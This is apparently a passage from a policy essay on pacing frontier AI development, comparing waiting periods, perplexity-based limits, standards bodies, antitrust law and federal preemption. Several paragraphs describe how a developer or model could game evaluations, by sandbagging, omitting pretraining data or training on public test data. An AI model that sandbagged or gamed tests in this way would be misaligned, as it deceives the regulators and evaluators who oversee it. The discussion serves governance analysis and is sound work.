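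| **Hassabis's standards body** | The body's members or experts | The tests the body adopts | The body votes on a new standard | None, unless a law or contract adds one | The largest companies dominate the body |
| **Amodei's principles** | Congress, with an agency or licensed testers | A new model much more capable than earlier ones | The agency extends the wait, but a shorter minimum needs a new law | The agency or testers block training or release | Too few testers, or disputes over which models count |
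| **Altman and Brockman's limits** | The developers, by agreement | Perplexity and other test results | The developers agree on a new limit | None named | The measure misses a danger and nobody agrees on a better one |

Of the five, only the accord and SB 315 have been adopted, and neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei's plan is the firmest, but it was still an outline in early December. Diario TI says his plan differs from OpenAI's mainly in who decides, since Amodei wants a law and OpenAI wants an agreement among developers. The plans are compatible in other ways, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure.

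### What a waiting period can do without revision

Amodei's waiting period has an advantage over most thresholds because it becomes more restrictive as automated research speeds up, without anyone having to amend the rule. If a developer takes 180 days to build each model, a 60-day wait stretches the cycle to 240 days and cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI shortens the building time to 20 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 80 days and cuts the pace by three quarters.

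If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen that wait over time.

But the wait limits only the number of steps, so a developer could make each model a larger advance. It could also release a series of small updates and argue that none was a new frontier model. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, but the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. An agency would therefore need staff who could judge what a model was doing inside the company.

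Testing before release needs even more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for government testing is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If five companies did the same, the agency would have 20 models to test in about five weeks. Four teams that each needed two weeks per model would finish ten. Officials would then have to delay the other ten or approve them without testing, and a company that expected approval without testing would have less reason to prepare for the test.

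### A limit that stops tracking danger

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower is better. A model that narrows the possibilities to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test data. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written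 reasoning.

The measure has a clear advantage over training computation because it also reflects gains from more efficient pretraining, which require no extra chips. But it covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time, including its reasoning models.

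Suppose four developers agree in February 2027 not to train a model with a perplexity score below 0.70 until they can monitor such models reliably. In June, one of them, C, discovers a better method of training models after pretraining. C applies it to a base model that scores 0.74, which the agreement allows. The finished model can break into well-defended networks, an ability that all four developers had expected only in models scoring below 0.70. The perplexity score is still 0.74 because C has not changed the base model.

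C's staff notice the new ability in the first week, when they run security tests, but the agreement does not require them to report it. An embedded evaluator might see the results in the third week. If C has no evaluator, outsiders learn about the ability when C releases the model in the twelfth week. The other three developers then ask for a stricter limit. Only the four developers can change the agreement, so C would have to accept a rule that for now restrains only C. C replies, correctly, that it has kept to the existing limit. The others start to copy its method while they negotiate, and by the thirtieth week all four have models as dangerous as the ones they had agreed to delay, though none has broken the agreement.

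OpenAI's proposal to use "other evaluations" alongside perplexity could prevent this, but only if the developers decide beforehand what happens when the measures disagree. They could write a procedure like this into the agreement:

1. Any embedded evaluator who finds a listed danger can stop the developer from using or releasing that model for 30 days.
2. A panel from outside the companies confirms or lifts the stop before the 30 days are over.
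3. If the panel confirms it, the stop continues while the panel chooses a better measure, which it must do within another 90 days.
4. Any looser limit takes effect only after 90 days' notice.

In the example, the evaluator would stop C's model in the third week, the panel would decide by about the seventh, and all four developers would have a new measure by about the twentieth. The developers would still have to give up their veto in February, before they knew which of them would make the discovery, and they would have to accept false alarms. If four alarms in five were mistaken, they would lose up to four months of work with harmless models for each real danger the evaluators caught.

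Tightening limits quickly and loosening them slowly could also repeat the history of American nuclear regulation, in which requirements mostly accumulated. To avoid that, each stricter limit could expire after a year unless the panel published new evidence for keeping it. The panel should also say when it sets a limit what evidence would persuade it to let that limit expire.

A waiting period would also help here. If an argument over a broken measure lasted 30 weeks, a 14-day wait would let developers build up to 15 generations of models, each helping to build the next, compared with three under a 60-day wait.

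Gaming the test is harder to deal with. A developer could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining so that its base model scored badly on the agreed data, then add them in a later stage. If the test data were public, a company could also train on them to look more advanced than it was. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Developers can compare models if they cooperate. Microsoft's AI division has reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on the same data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. A binding limit would need an outside tester to keep the test data secret.

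### Writing the changes into the law

Legislators can also decide in advance how a rule will change. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes laws with triggers and sliding scales that take effect as AI becomes more powerful. Such a law might require chatbots to show more of their reasoning as they become more capable, or ban developers from training models on human behavioural weaknesses once the models reach a certain benchmark. Companies would know the rules long before having to follow them. The Institute for Progress similarly describes pacing as a response that governments would prepare now and use if automated AI research brought serious risks.

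This approach partly answers Kydland and Prescott's problem, since legislators choose the response before a particular company or rival puts pressure on them. Skladany adds that legislators could still amend the law later. That is useful if the trigger turns out to be wrong, but it also lets a company lobby for an amendment as soon as it gets near the trigger.

Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, thinks conditional rules would work less well in practice than in theory. If the condition is vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel, companies cannot tell when the rule will apply. If it is a specific test, developers can train for it or sandbag, making a model perform badly on purpose to stay outside the rule. Leicht also expects legislators to get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

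His political argument dates from July 2025 and looks weaker now that, as Lotz reports, calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington. The measurement problem remains. The procedure in the example doesn't rely entirely on either kind of condition, because a specific limit applies until a panel finds that it has failed. Companies would still face some of the uncertainty that worries Leicht, but they would know who could change the limit and how long the decision would take.

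### Rules that keep smaller rivals out

According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let the largest companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". The worry is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. A $50 million bill for auditors and lawyers would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that brings in $500 million.

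SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply many of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute whether this threshold protects them from higher compliance costs, according to an article in Lawfare, which recommends looking at what they actually experience. For instance, a start-up that builds on a large company's model might have to accept new contract terms even though the law exempts it.

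A rule's effect on competition also depends on what it restricts. An expensive licence for every AI developer would protect the leading companies, whereas a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders while others could keep catching up. In July, Altman said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the biggest developers close the market nor look like collusion, Inc. Russia reports. He added that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for putting AI in the hands of a few companies.

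Standards bodies are especially easy to dominate. In 1980 an American association that writes fire safety standards was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel companies that stood to lose customers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel company that led much of this effort was not immune from an antitrust suit. An AI standards body could reduce the danger by limiting any one industry's votes and publishing the technical reasons for each decision. It would also need members who understood frontier models but did not depend on the leading companies for income, and there may be few such people.

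### Who checks the regulator

Le Pogam also charges that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, which is unfair to Amodei's earlier proposal. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

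Amodei's model for the new regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose history shows how an agency can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing played down a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA did so two days later, after many other countries had.

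Foreign regulators were a useful check because Boeing could not capture all of them at once. Officials could ground the aircraft within days because they had emergency authority, but Congress took until December 2020 to change the certification system. The case suggests that an AI regulator would also need the power to stop a model quickly while legislators took longer to decide on a permanent rule.

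The choice of testers matters for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Private assessors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they test can choose and pay them, but a government would remove much of that incentive if it collected the fees and assigned the assessors.

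Government testers may be more independent of companies but more exposed to political pressure. An administration could approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's, or reject a model because of its answers to political questions. Judges could limit this if the law listed the relevant dangers, required written reasons for decisions and gave companies a quick appeal. These safeguards work less well against an honest but doctrinaire official, who could follow every procedure and still judge models by doctrine. Fixed terms and evaluators from more than one institution would make it harder for one person to impose a doctrine on every decision.

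### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to restrict output is one of the clearest examples, because it usually raises prices. If four AI companies agreed not to release stronger models for six months, a court could see the agreement as a cartel even if their safety concerns were sincere.

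Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception.

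Amodei and Altman draw different conclusions. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, as The Indian Express reports. Altman said that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before they started to reassure the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do:

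| Action | Antitrust risk | How much it could slow a race |
|---|---|---|
| **One company delays its own model** | Very low, since there is no agreement | Little, unless rivals respond |
| **Companies share test methods and incident reports** | Fairly low if they leave out prices and product plans | Indirectly, by making restraint easier to trust |
| **Companies adopt a common safety standard** | Moderate, and higher if it excludes rivals | Some, if meeting the standard takes time |
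| **Companies agree on release dates or a limit on capability** | High without a law that allows it | A great deal, if they keep the agreement |

The actions that would slow a race most are therefore the ones with the greatest legal risk. The White House accord may make the companies more willing to talk, but a president cannot repeal the Sherman Act. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, customers, competitors and state attorneys general could, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

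Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law if a government agency had approved them, and could keep the exemption narrow. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement for national defence. An AI exemption could require companies to publish their agreements and could expire after two or three years, so that they would have to show again that the danger justified the loss of competition. Alternatively, a law could impose the same waiting period on every frontier developer, so that the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

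### Federal law and stricter state laws

States have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Congress could override these state laws by passing a federal law that preempts them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. The White House and its allies in Congress renewed their effort to block state laws in June 2026, and the dispute was still unresolved at the beginning of December.

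Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening tort liability, which lets injured people sue. A company that complied with every AI regulation could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but would let federal law override state rules on more ordinary questions such as content labels and deepfakes. Altman says OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

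Supporters of preemption have a good argument about the pace of development. A company trains one frontier model for the whole country. If federal law required a 60-day wait and California required 90, the company would probably wait 90 days everywhere. One state could then slow American AI development, even through a badly written law, although most voters live elsewhere.

If Congress displaced state laws and then left its own rule unchanged for ten years, no state could correct the mistake. State laws protect against a federal rule that goes out of date or an administration that refuses to enforce it. They also let legislators compare approaches before Congress copies one of them. Liability can also adapt, because a jury can consider a danger that did not exist when legislators wrote the rule. However, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that proposals to make companies liable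 for severe harm still lack a workable standard, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

Congress could keep a uniform rule without making it permanent. It could let federal law override state limits only on the subjects the law covers, and only while an agency reviews the federal limit every year and publishes its reasons for keeping or changing it. If the agency missed a review, states could set their own limits again. Companies that wanted one national rule would have a reason to press the agency to keep it up to date, though they would probably also press for a weak one.
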